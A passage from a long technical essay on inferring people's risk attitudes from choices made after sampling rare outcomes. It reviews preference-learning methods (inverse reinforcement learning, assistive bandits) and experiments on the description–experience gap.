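Recording the samples greatly reduces the number of people needed to estimate α. If n and σ are known and α is 1, a standard error of 0.05 takes about 150 people whose draws the researcher recorded, about 710 whose draws nobody recorded, or about 180 who knew the odds. Recorded samplers provide more information per person than people who knew the odds because one loss in nine draws makes the loss seem 11 percent likely, about twice its true probability, and the sampler's choice then depends more strongly on how bad a loss of 20 feels.

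The noise setting matters even with the right model of the sample. The people in the original nine-draw example chose without noise, and 63 percent of them gambled. If the learner averages over samples but keeps σ fixed at 1, it infers an α of 0.73 for them, slightly worse than the naive estimate of 0.75. Records of each person's draws would show that everyone who drew no losses gambled and everyone else declined, so there was no noise. But the learner could then infer only that α is above 0.73, the value at which one loss in nine draws makes the gamble as bad as the sure loss.

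All of this assumes that people take their samples at face value. Someone who uses Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a loss at 1 in 11 after nine blanks, and with α = 1 would gamble only 31 percent of the time. That rate would show the learner that its model of people's beliefs is wrong, because the face-value model predicts that people with blank samples gamble more than half the time at any level of noise.

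### When nobody recorded the sample

Without records, the learner has to estimate n along with α, and different combinations of the two can produce the same share of people who gamble. Suppose people with α = 1 decide from only five outcomes. With σ at 1, 57.5 percent of them gamble. The share would be the same with six outcomes and an α of 0.92, seven and 0.90, or nine and 0.88. A learner that assumed nine outcomes would therefore estimate α at 0.88, no better than the naive learner's estimate, which is also 0.88.

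One more problem breaks the tie. Keep the sure loss at 1 and raise the possible loss from 20 to 200.

| Explanation | Gamble when the loss is 20 | Gamble when the loss is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes, α = 1 | 58% | 57% |
| Nine outcomes, α = 0.88 | 58% | 46% |
| Knows the odds, α = 0.88 | 58% | 1% |

Almost everyone who has seen a loss of 200 declines, whichever of these exponents they have. The share who gamble is therefore the share with blank samples times 73 percent, or 0.95^n · 0.73, so n can be calculated without knowing α. The same change of payoffs misled the learner with an adjustable weight, because that learner assumed the weight stayed the same when the loss grew. A learner that averages over samples does not assume this, so it can use the same data to estimate the sample size.

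A single σ for every problem is too crude. The model predicts that people choosing between losing 1 and losing nothing will choose to lose nothing 73 percent of the time, but real people would do so nearly every time. Although such a choice would in principle measure the noise on its own, it is safer to estimate the noise from gambles like the ones in question.

In some recent work, a program chooses the extra problems. Researchers had already found that rewards learned from watching an expert transfer better when the environments are chosen deliberately than when they are picked at random. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds algorithms that make this choice with a guarantee on how much data they need. The demonstrators are experts, though, and a version for people who have only sampled would also have to choose problems that reveal n.

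The Technion data show how much the estimate depends on records of what each student saw. Of the 25 students who sampled the backup gamble, 18 took it, and the naive learner infers an α of 0.75 from these choices. But 10 of those 18 had never seen the loss of 32, so the evidence on curvature comes from the 15 students who had seen it, 8 of whom gambled.

If each of the 15 students had drawn seven times from the option with the loss, roughly the median number of draws per option, and seen the loss once, their choices would imply an α of 0.80. Seeing it once in ten draws would imply 0.95, and once in twelve would imply 1.03. So the same eight gamblers could be risk-seeking, almost neutral or slightly risk-averse. With only 15 students, chance could also shift the estimate by nearly a tenth in either direction.

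Outside the laboratory, such records have to be collected without an experimenter's log. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a system that monitors a person at home and infers what they believe about their surroundings. The system's estimates matched the person's beliefs much more closely than those beliefs matched the truth, although the experiment assumed that the person perceives everything in view perfectly. A system like this could detect that someone has never seen a drive fail, but inferring what they believe about failure rates would still take a model like the one above.

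### Inferring beliefs and tastes together

Researchers in machine learning reached a similar repair by another route. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated people walking through a small grid of streets to a place to eat: a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two donut stores. For them, an explanation of a walk is a complete description of a walker, including how much they like each restaurant, which ones they think are open, how strongly they discount delayed rewards, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how noisy their choices are. Their program considers many such walkers and applies Bayes' rule:

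P(walker | path) ∝ P(path | walker) · P(walker)

In one example, a walker takes a long route that ends at the café, and the noodle shop is closed. They may have been avoiding the donut store, or they may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. If they probably thought the shop was open, the path suggests they like noodles a lot. If they probably thought it was closed, the path is equally likely however much they like noodles. Similarly, the choices of people with blank samples reveal nothing about how much they mind a loss they don't expect.

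In another example, a walker goes to the donut store twice and the café once. A model without temptation infers that they prefer donuts. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because a person may plan to go there and give in to temptation on the way. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations of similar walks, and explanations involving temptation got the highest ratings. This shows that the program's inferences are somewhat like people's. The study couldn't test whether the program identified the walkers' real preferences, because the walkers weren't real people.

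A successor, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), estimates a language model's preferences in a repeated game together with the parameters that govern how the model turns those preferences into moves. It samples many plausible combinations of the two and then looks only at the preferences, so the estimates reflect uncertainty about the decision process. If we did the same for the 57.5 percent of people who gambled in the example above, we would report an α anywhere between 0.88 and 1 without assuming a particular sample size.

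Uncertain decisions can also be more informative than clear ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who is well and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so the learner has to find the probability at which the doctor starts treating. If every case is clear, any threshold fits and the learner can't find c. Otherwise, the number of decisions it needs is proportional to 1/(p_c · ε), where ε is the allowed error and p_c measures how many cases fall close to the threshold.

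Nine noise-free draws showed only that α is above 0.73 because they can produce only beliefs of 0, 11 percent, 22 percent and so on. Someone who takes the sample at face value switches when the chance of a loss is 1/20^α, which is 5 percent for a risk-neutral person, and none of those beliefs is close to 5 percent. People who saw one loss in 19 draws believe the chance is 5.3 percent, and those who saw one in 21 believe it is 4.8 percent. If the first group declines and the second gambles, α must lie between 0.98 and 1.02. This difference in choices caused the naive learner's worst errors, with estimates of 1.14 from people with 19 draws and 0.11 from people with 21, but it gives the repaired learner its most precise estimate.

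Laidlaw and Russell assume that the learner and the decision maker both know how the evidence relates to the truth. Suppose a doctor treats patients when she believes their risk of a heart attack is at least 10 percent, because she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment. But she has seen few heart attacks and estimates the risk at half its true value. She then starts treating at a true risk of 20 percent, and the learner concludes that she considers a missed heart attack only four times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell also cite the description–experience gap as a reason to observe real decisions rather than ask people hypothetical questions. For rare events, though, observing decisions introduces its own distortion unless the learner knows what the person has seen.

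Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, try to separate goals from beliefs when a person compares two clips of behavior. A common method scores a clip by adding up the rewards in it. They add V, the person's own estimate of what will happen after the clip ends:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

In their example, a robot is looking for treasure on a grid. A person prefers a clip in which the robot moves left because they mistakenly think that the left edge leads around to the right. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct would infer that the person values being on the left. With V in the model, the learner can attribute the preference to the false belief.

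The theorem applies to any rewards and any V that together reproduce all of the person's comparisons. Under its conditions, the rewards alone rank complete futures as the person would, even if V is wrong. In simulations, a learner using this model recovered the rewards from noisy choices by people with false beliefs.

Applied to backups, the method would have a respondent compare finished stories, such as one in which a person spends an afternoon copying files and one in which they skip it and lose everything. The failure has already happened in the second story, so the respondent's idea of the odds affects only what they expect afterwards. A record of skipped backups contains no such comparisons, so someone would have to ask for them. The theorem also requires the respondent to believe that how a story ends makes no difference in the long run. That seems reasonable for a robot on a grid,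 but much less so for someone who loses the only photographs of a parent.

### Learning from people who are still learning

People who face a risk repeatedly learn about it as they choose, so a preference learner may be able to use the order of their choices. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, in which someone picks repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers a robot that sees which options a person picks but not the rewards. The person has four options, each giving a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise.

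In simulations, a robot watched a person make five choices using one of five learning strategies, and was scored on how much probability it then gave the true payoff rates. A score of zero means the robot learned nothing from the choices, and a negative score means it would have done better to ignore them. When the robot had the right model of the strategy, all five scores were positive, although two were only 0.02 and 0.03. When it assumed that the person already knew the payoffs, three scores fell to between −0.23 and −0.30.

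The robot could also override the person's choices, so such mistakes could harm the person. One simulated person usually picked the option with the best record and occasionally picked at random. Over 50 rounds, a robot with the right model raised this person's earnings by 2.13 points, and a robot that assumed the person knew the payoffs lowered them by 3.95. Chan and colleagues also proved that a robot that copies the person's most frequent choice can keep a learner on a bad option forever. Someone who tries an unfamiliar option, gets its rare bad outcome and never returns would get no help from such a robot.

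People who learn poorly on their own can be easier to help than better learners. A person who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss does poorly alone, but a robot with no record of the outcomes can infer from each switch that a loss has just occurred. With the robot's help, this person came within 3.5 points of the best possible earnings, nearly as close as the best strategy without help, which came within 3.2.

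Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, use the moment when a learner gives up on an option as a measure of how bad it is. They prove that no method can estimate an option's average payoff much more accurately than the number of times the demonstrator tried it allows. Payoffs run from 0 to 1 and each option's average lies between a quarter and three quarters. The error in the worst case is then at least

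(1/16) · 1/√(number of tries)

For an option tried nine times, that is about 2 percent of the payoff range. Their estimators come close to this limit, but only when the demonstrator's strategy is known. They also show that choices reveal almost nothing if someone tries every option at random for a fixed period and then sticks with the best, because the trial period looks the same whatever the payoffs are. Free sampling in the laboratory is similar, so the learner needs the outcomes as well as the clicks.

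In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) present a method that infers both how a decision maker's beliefs changed over years and what the true payoffs were. They tested it on simulated doctors who matched donated livers to real patient records. For three kinds of learning doctor, the error in the estimated payoffs fell from about 0.25 with standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to about 0.15. For a doctor who learned and then partly forgot, the two methods were almost tied, at 0.246 and 0.251.

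They then applied a more flexible version to American transplant records and found that blood clotting and kidney function gained importance in the 2000s, which fits the introduction in 2002 of a severity score that relies on both. The flexible version lets beliefs drift in any smooth way, but it no longer estimates the true payoffs. The version that does estimate them assumes that payoffs vary around their average in a bell curve, which fits a rare loss poorly because most people see an outcome better than the average and a few see one far worse. Hüyük and colleagues claim only to describe how a person is effectively behaving, not to find anyone's real intentions.

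Later work has mostly improved the computation or the guarantees. *IBCB* (2024) turns learning from an expert's evolving choices into a standard optimization problem, and it fitted test data slightly better than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (0.84 against 0.82). *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) combines learning with risk aversion and lets the robot observe which class of reward each choice produced, so the robot in effect records the sample.

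Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what an observer is guaranteed to learn from a person's choices. If the person's average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero, the observer can find that option by copying the person's latest choice, but no method can always recover how much better it is than the rest. If the person chooses by the logit rule and their estimates of the payoffs converge on the truth, the observer can recover the sizes of the payoffs from how often the person picks each option, as long as the observer knows the sum of the payoffs.

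Neither guarantee covers people who rely on small samples, because their estimates don't converge. In Barron and Erev's experiments, people mostly passed up an option with a rare prize through several hundred choices, even though it paid more on average. An observer who applied the logit result would mistake this lasting error for a stable preference.

### When the model of the chooser is wrong

Every repair so far needs a model of how people learn. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn that model from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated people who navigated a grid with various biases, including over- and underconfidence about the chance of slipping. They trained a neural network to predict these people's behavior from their rewards, then ran it backwards to infer the rewards behind new behavior.

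Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result shows that a learner cannot infer both a person's biases and their values from behavior without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. Learning the biases helped a little, but an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did much better than their neural network, which planned only approximately. They recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and assuming a known bias. Our repaired learner takes this approach by assuming that people choose from samples and learning only the sample size and the noise from data.

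Getting the kind of bias right may matter more than getting its strength right. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several biases, including optimism and an illusion of control over chance. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right bias at the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality, which sometimes did worse than not learning at all. They also found that most of the biases, at some strength, made behavior more informative than perfect rationality did, provided the learner had the correct model. The 150 recorded samplers, who were as informative as 180 informed people, are a small example.

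In the gamble, the right kind of model helps only if it assumes a roughly correct sample size. If people decide from five outcomes and the learner assumes nine, its estimate of 0.88 is no better than the naive one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether small errors in the model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred values. In the worst case they can. For any set of observed actions, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and yet whose inferred values are badly wrong. But the construction changes the person's behavior at precisely the observed actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues prove that

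average squared error in values ≤ (2/c) · (average gap between model and person)

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c measures how quickly the observed behavior becomes less probable as the assumed values move away from the best fit.

The researchers tested this with ten people playing a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed skilled play inferred the wrong position for the pad. The error in the inferred position fell as the researchers adjusted the model from skilled play toward how these people actually played.

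The naive learner's errors in our gamble follow this pattern at first. When the share of people who gamble is 3 percentage points above the 50% that the true odds predict, the learner's estimate of α is off by 0.04. The error is 0.12 at 7.5 points and 0.25 at 13 points. But at 22 points, the gap among people with 21 draws, the error is 0.89.

The condition behind the bound also fails for the people who matter most here, those who have never seen the loss. They gamble at the same rate however bad the loss would be for them, so their behavior doesn't become less probable as the assumed values change. For them c is zero, and the bound places no limit on the error. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their bound where its condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

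*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) addresses errors about beliefs more directly. It studies a learner that infers rewards from comparisons using a slightly wrong model of how beliefs form. The error in the inferred rewards comes partly from limited data and partly from the error in the beliefs. More comparisons reduce the first part, but the second remains until the model of beliefs is corrected.

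People may also not know that an option exists. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers learners that are wrong about which options a person could have chosen, for instance because the person couldn't judge a cheaper product. Some of these mistakes do little harm, but the worst push the learner toward the opposite of the person's real values. Because the harm varies so much, the paper suggests designers could deliberately favor the less harmful mistakes.

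The learner similarly has to choose what sample size to assume. When people with α = 1 used five outcomes and the learner assumed nine, it estimated α as 0.88, and nothing indicated an error. If those people instead used nine outcomes, 53 percent of them would gamble. A learner that assumed seven would then estimate α as about 1.07, and one that assumed six or five would find no exponent that fits.

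A learner that assumes people saw more outcomes than they did makes them look risk-seeking, while assuming too few makes them look slightly risk-averse or causes the learner to fail visibly. For a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points, an assistant using an exponent of 1.07 would pay up to about 1.5 points for protection worth 1 point, and one using 0.88 would pay at most about 0.4.

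## Experiments that separate information from attitude

The repaired learner must estimate how many outcomes a person relied on and whether the person took them at face value. Experimenters can control both. They can record every draw, fix the number of draws, or let people see the whole gamble. If the samplers' apparent attitude to risk comes only from what they saw, it should disappear when samplers and readers have the same information, or when the analyst replaces the true odds with the frequencies each person saw.

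### Replacing the true odds with the sampled ones

*"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* (Fox and Hadar, 2006) separates three errors that can affect a choice between gambles. The frequency a person sees may differ from the true probability, which is sampling error. The person may then misjudge the frequency they saw. Finally, they may give the judged probability too much or too little weight, and prospect theory describes only this last error.

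One argument is that sampling error accounts for almost the whole description–experience gap. In one problem at the Technion, people chose between a 2.5 percent chance of 32 and a 25 percent chance of 3. If 100 people draw eight times from each option, about 82 will see only zeros from the first, and about 10 will see only zeros from the second. About 73 will see only zeros from the first and at least one 3 from the second, so the choice will appear to them to be between nothing and a possible 3. If they take the possible 3, that is weak evidence of how they treat small probabilities. *Description- versus experience-based choice* reports that, across the whole Technion experiment, 78 percent of participants had seen the rare event less often than its probability implied when they chose.

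Fox and Hadar applied prospect theory to the raw Technion data, using Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters. When they used the true odds, the theory correctly predicted 27 percent of the samplers' choices. When they used the frequencies each student had seen, it correctly predicted 69 percent, compared with 63 percent for students who read the odds. They concluded that the call for a separate theory of decisions from experience was premature.

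Much of that 69 percent came from easy predictions, however. In 66 of the 150 choices the student had never seen the rare event, and 64 of those choices went the way any sensible theory would predict for someone who didn't know about it. The theory got about 103 choices right overall, so it predicted only about 39 of the other 84, which is no better than tossing a coin. (The figure shifts a little depending on how one counts the few students who saw only zeros from both buttons.) The reanalysis is good evidence that missing information drove the gap, but weak evidence that the samplers weighted the events they did see in the same way as readers.

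Fox and Hadar also repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben Gurion University, who made choices and estimated the probabilities. The median correlation between a student's estimates and the frequencies they had seen was 0.97, partly because the options ranged from very unlikely to certain. Among the low-probability options alone, it was 0.84. The typical student's estimates were off by 6 percentage points on average, an error that matters much more for a 10 percent chance than for an 80 percent one. Prospect theory fitted 63 percent of the choices when Fox and Hadar used the students' own estimates and 40 percent when they used the true odds. So after brief free sampling, people can mostly report what they saw, whereas Barron and Yechiam's students overestimated the chance of a loss they had met repeatedly.

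### Readers and samplers with the same frequencies

Another approach, which researchers call yoking, is to give readers the information that samplers had. In *Biased samples not mode of presentation*, Rakow, Demes and Newell (2008) showed some participants a written summary of the outcomes that other participants had drawn. These readers chose almost as the samplers had, and Rakow and colleagues concluded that the way people receive the information has no effect of its own.

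Other experimenters changed the samples. Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) arranged 40 draws from each option so that the frequencies matched the true odds. Barron and Ursino had students draw every ball from two boxes.

In *Decisions From Experience and Statistical Probabilities* (Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig, 2010), 40 students in Basel chose between a sure amount, stated in writing, and a deck of cards they could draw from. Each student chose after 5 draws and again after 10, 20, 35 and 50. Another 40 students each read the frequencies that one student in the first group had seen at each of those points, expressed as percentages.

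The table gives the gaps in percentage points, averaged over the problems in each study, counting differences in the unexpected direction as negative. The figures for Rakow and Ungemach come from Hau and colleagues' review, and those for Hau's own experiment follow from the choice shares they list.

| Study | What the samplers saw | Gap when readers got the true odds and samplers drew freely or at random | Gap when both groups had the same frequencies |
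|---|---|---|---|
| Rakow and colleagues | About 15 draws in all | 24 | 5 or 6 |
| Hau and colleagues, early choice | 5 draws from the deck | 23 | 1 |
| Hau and colleagues, late choice | 50 draws from the deck | 20 | 10 |
| Ungemach and colleagues | 40 draws from each option in the matched group | 31 | 19 |
| Barron and Ursino | All 100 balls in each box | not measured | 18 |

Equalizing information removes nearly all of the gap when people make few draws, but leaves half of it or more when they make many. This seems backwards, because longer samples are closer to the true odds and should leave less to explain.

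Hau and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amplification effect, in which short samples exaggerate the difference between two options. After 5 draws, the deck's average typically differed from the sure amount by 1.30 Swiss francs. After 50 draws, the typical difference was 0.44, and the true difference was 0.20. A student who has drawn five zeros and a student who reads "100% chance to win 0" will both take the sure money, whatever their attitudes to risk. A short sample can therefore hide a real difference between the groups by making the choice obvious. Hau and colleagues found the same amplification in Rakow's data, where the samples' averages typically differed by 2 points and the true difference was 0.125. The easy predictions in Fox and Hadar's reanalysis have the same weakness.

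In the Basel data, the gap that remained between samplers and readers after 50 draws was almost all in the gambles with a likely win. When the deck had an 80 or 90 percent chance of paying, samplers gambled 53 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for readers of the same frequencies and 24 percent for readers of the true odds. When the chance was 10 or 20 percent, samplers and readers of the same frequencies both gambled 35 percent of the time. An analyst who fully corrected for what the samplers saw would still find them more willing than readers to gamble on a likely win.

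Poor memory is one possible reason for the gap, since samplers may forget some of the zeros they drew. Hau and colleagues tested this with another 40 students, who could see every past card on the screen when they chose. After 50 draws, these students gambled on the likely wins 65 percent of the time, which is further from the readers' rate than the rate of the samplers who relied on memory. Drawing more cards doesn't close the gap either. In an earlier set of experiments from the same group, the gap was 27 points at a median of 11 draws, 13 points at 33 draws and 15 points at 100.

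In Barron and Ursino's experiment, missing events made nobody's choice easy, and most of the students kept a tally. Prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters predicted about 61 percent of the readers' choices, but only about 40 percent of the samplers'. The theory failed this test, which was harder than Fox and Hadar's, although each student was close to indifferent on paper.

Printing someone's sampled frequency as a probability does not give a reader quite the same information, though. Return to the person who has drawn nine blanks from the gamble with a possible loss of 20. A yoked reader would learn that the chance of the loss is zero and could be certain that the gamble beats losing 1 point. The sampler can't be certain of that. If every probability of a loss seemed equally likely at the start, then after nine blanks the chance that the true probability is below 5 percent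 is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, call this quantity statistical confidence. They separated its effect from the effect of drawing by adding a group that read the record of someone else's sample, knowing that it was a sample. The usual two groups either drew samples themselves or read the same frequencies presented as the actual probabilities. Everyone knew which outcomes were possible, and the samplers' draws stayed on the screen, so neither ignorance of the outcomes nor bad memory can explain a difference between the groups. They analyzed only choices in which the sampler had seen both outcomes and had drawn at least five times, which removes the easy cases.

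In an experiment with 214 students and 299 online workers, the odds of a choice that looked like underweighting were 1.58 times as high for people who drew their own samples as for people who read the probabilities, and 1.36 times as high as for people who read sample records. About a third of the gap between samplers and readers of probabilities came from having a sample instead of a known probability, and the rest from drawing the sample oneself. The confidence interval for the second ratio runs from 0.96 to 1.95, so the effect of drawing alone could be zero. The experiment still shows that a yoked description is an imperfect control, and that some of the apparent effect of experience is a reasonable response to not knowing the probabilities.

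Readers and samplers also differ in how noisy their choices are. *Beware of black swans* (2014) concludes that a robust gap between the two groups remains without sampling error, and that it may partly reflect the different errors analysts assume for the two kinds of choice. A learner that uses a single σ for both groups could mistake the difference in noise for a difference in taste for risk.

### Measuring utility whatever the weights

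Choices in these experiments depend on both the utility of the payoffs and the weights on the probabilities. Aydogan and Gao separated the two with the trade-off method, which measures utility without the analyst needing to know how a person weights probabilities.

The student compares two gambles that depend on the same 33 percent chance. One pays €24 if the event happens and €17 if it doesn't. The other pays a larger amount, x₁, if the event happens but only €9 if it doesn't. The computer adjusts x₁ until the student finds the two about equally good. If w is the weight on the 33 percent chance, then

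w · u(24) + (1 − w) · u(17) = w · u(x₁) + (1 − w) · u(9)

and rearranging gives

u(x₁) − u(24) = [(1 − w) / w] · [u(17) − u(9)]

The computer then puts x₁ where the 24 was and looks for an x₂ that makes the student indifferent again. The right-hand side of the equation hasn't changed, so the step from x₁ to x₂ must add exactly as much utility as the step from 24 to x₁. The value of w doesn't matter as long as it is the same in both questions, so it could even reflect a false belief about the dice that decided the gamble.

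Aydogan and Gao repeated this until they had five steps of equal utility for each student. The steps are also equal in euros if u is a straight line, and they grow if each further euro adds less utility than the one before. The median amounts were 58, 80, 102, 134 and 160, and the steps between them did not grow steadily. Among the 88 students in the analysis, the median exponent α was 0.99 and the mean was 1.05, though 30 students had an exponent significantly below 1 and 23 had one significantly above it.

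The exponents were about the same for students who later read the odds as for those who later sampled. This comparison can't show whether sampling changes utility, because all the students answered these questions beforehand, about gambles with stated odds. The method gives an estimate of each student's utility that the sampling stage could not have distorted.

With that estimate, the computer built seven choices for each student between a gamble and a sure amount that would be exactly as good if the student took probabilities at face value. For example, a student with α = 1 and amounts of 58 and 160 would choose between a sure €63 and a gamble with a 5 percent chance of €160 and otherwise €58. Taking the gamble means giving the 5 percent chance more than 5 percent of the weight, and taking the sure amount means giving it less. Curved utility can no longer explain the choice.

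For 45 of the students, the screen showed the contents of an urn with 20 balls. The other 43 drew all 20 balls one at a time from each urn, so the frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities. They could take notes, and some recorded every ball while others wrote down only the amounts or nothing.

The readers overweighted small chances, as prospect theory predicts. The Bayes factor in favor of overweighting was 28 at a 5 percent chance and about 9 at 10 percent. For the samplers there was no evidence either way at 5 percent, and at 10 percent the data favored underweighting by a factor of about 9. Both groups underweighted large chances, but the samplers did so less. Aydogan and Gao then sorted the students by the shape of their weighting curves:

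| Shape of the weighting curve | Read the contents | Drew every ball |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse S (rare events get too much weight) | 51% | 42% |
| S (rare events get too little weight) | 9% | 23% |
| Pessimistic (all chances of the better prize get too little weight) | 36% | 33% |
| Optimistic | 4% | 2% |

They also fitted a curve to each group, with γ for its bend and δ for its height:

w(q) = δ · q^γ / (δ · q^γ + (1 − q)^γ)

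A γ below 1 gives an inverse S in this formula, as in Tversky and Kahneman's, but values of γ are not comparable between the two. The estimated γ was 0.43 for readers and 0.61 for samplers, so the samplers' curve was less bent, but the range of plausible values for the difference, from −0.52 to 0.16, includes zero. In a simple comparison of the choices, however, samplers overweighted rare outcomes less than readers did (p = 0.031).

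Aydogan and Gao describe the result as a reduced inverse S and stress that it is not a reversed one. This is accurate about the bend, but it doesn't mean that the samplers overweighted long shots, because both curves are low as well as bent. With the estimated parameters, a 5 percent chance gets a weight of 0.10 from readers and 0.05 from samplers, and a 10 percent chance gets 0.14 and 0.08. So after full sampling, the typical person gave a 5 percent chance a weight close to its actual probability. A preference learner that applied the readers' weights to these samplers would greatly overestimate how much they liked long shots.

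### Keeping the true odds on purpose

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description–Experience gap*, measured utility separately under each way of learning the odds, so their experiment can show whether sampling changes utility. They randomly assigned 198 people in Nottingham to five groups. Each gamble was a deck of 40 cards in two colors, one of which paid more. People knew the payoffs when they chose, and the groups differed only in how they learned the mix of colors.

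For each gamble, the computer offered a series of five sure amounts and homed in on the one that the person found as good as the gamble. Seven gambles used the same deck, with a 25 percent chance of the better prize. Four of these differed only in the size of the prize, which, as we saw, can't reveal curvature. The other three also paid something if the person lost, and comparing their prices with the rest gives α and the weight on the 25 percent chance together. For the remaining decks, with a prize of £16 or nothing, the weight follows from the price z:

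weight = (z / 16)^α

The table shows the median exponents and the median weights on a rare win and on a likely win.

| How people learned about the deck | Exponent α | Weight on a 5% chance of £16 | Weight on a 95% chance of £16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the percentages | 1.06 | 0.121 | 0.628 |
| Drew all 40 cards, knew it was the whole deck, had a record on screen | 1.08 | 0.100 | 0.702 |
| The same, but did not know it was the whole deck | 1.10 | 0.070 | 0.736 |
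| Drew all 40 cards, knew it was the whole deck, had no record | 1.08 | 0.061 | 0.832 |
| Drew 18 of the 40 cards, had a record | 0.98 | 0.070 | 0.787 |
| Those in the 18-card group who saw the rare color too seldom | | 0.036 | 0.997 |

The exponents don't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.71), but they vary widely within each group. Among the readers, the middle half range from 0.84 to 1.38. So people here do differ in utility curvature, but sampling didn't noticeably shift it.

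The analysis of the 18-card group deliberately repeats the naive learner's mistake. Cubitt and colleagues had recorded the cards each person saw and could have used those frequencies. They used the true probabilities instead, so that the estimates would show the effect of the mismatch between the two. Where the cards happened to contain too few of the rare color, the inverse S disappeared. The median weight on a 5 percent chance was 0.036, against 0.121 for readers, and the median weight on a 90 percent chance was 0.996, against 0.754. Nominally this is an S-shaped curve, which researchers had taken as a sign that people underweight rare events. But most of these weights were not significantly different from the true probabilities, so the curve may equally be close to a straight line.

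People in the same group who saw the rare color too often gave the 5 percent chance a weight of 0.075 and the 95 percent chance a weight of 0.666. Everyone in the group came from the same pool and had the same instructions, and chance alone decided which cards each person drew. An analyst who knew only the choices and the true odds would have inferred two types of people with different attitudes to probability.

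A learner without a weighting curve would have to attribute the difference to α. If we treat each group's median prices as those of one typical person and use the true probability of 5 percent, the readers' prices imply an α of about 1.5, and the prices of the people who saw too few winning cards imply about 0.9. The learner would conclude that the first person seeks risk and the second is mildly risk-averse, although the curvature measured directly was close to 1 in every group.

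The sampled frequencies would not have been entirely right either. In the 5 percent deck, two of the 40 cards win, so seeing even one of them in 18 draws is slightly too often. Those who saw the winning color too seldom must therefore have seen none. The sample at face value would make the gamble worthless, yet the median person gave it a weight of 0.036, or somewhat more than 50 pence. They knew that the deck contained a second color, and Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of drawing it at 1 in 20. The matching group in the 95 percent deck had seen no losing card, and they priced the gamble at almost the full £16, as if they couldn't lose. Neither taking the sample at face value nor applying Laplace's rule covers both cases, because people allowed for a prize they hadn't seen but nearly ignored an unseen chance of losing it.

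Cubitt and colleagues also looked at the raw choices, without modeling utility or weights. For each of the six gambles with a rare outcome, they took the opening choice, in which the sure amount equaled the gamble's average payoff. The share of choices consistent with overweighting was 9.35 percentage points lower among samplers than among readers, close to the 9.7 points that Wulff and colleagues found across the literature. Drawing cards instead of reading percentages, losing the record of the draws, and not knowing whether the deck was complete each widened the gap a little. Seeing the rare color too seldom was the only factor that had a significant effect by itself.

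With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points. It does show that none of the other causes had an effect comparable to that of missing information. In the version published in 2022, Cubitt and colleagues still conclude that, after controlling for sampling error, people generally overweight rare events even when they learn about them by sampling.

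People's caution about even odds hardly changed with whether they read the odds or learned them by sampling. The median weight on a 50 percent chance of £16 was 0.36 for readers and between 0.31 and 0.35 for the four groups who drew cards. In Aydogan and Gao's experiment, 38 of 45 readers and 36 of 43 samplers gave an even chance less than half the weight. Utility for money was nearly linear in both experiments. This caution is a better candidate for a real attitude to risk than anything inferred from the samplers' choices about rare events. A learner confined to expected utility would wrongly attribute it to curved utility, because it could represent the caution only as a utility exponent well below 1.

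### What equal information leaves behind

Even when everyone saw all 40 cards, people who had no record of their draws gave small chances less weight than readers did. The difference was significant for a 2.5 percent chance, which they weighted at 0.019 against readers' 0.096, and marginally significant for 5 and 10 percent. Cubitt and colleagues suspect memory, but these people differed from readers in two ways, since they drew cards and also had no record. When they were compared directly with the group that had a record, the difference was significant at only one of nine probabilities, about what chance would produce in that many tests. Hau and colleagues found that showing people the record did not narrow the gap.

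People without a record may also know that they have forgotten some cards and become wary because they are unsure of the odds. In the experiments that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, people tended to prefer betting on an urn with known contents to betting on one with unknown contents. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion and usually treat it as a preference. If samplers show it and readers have no reason to, some of the gap between them would be a matter of taste.

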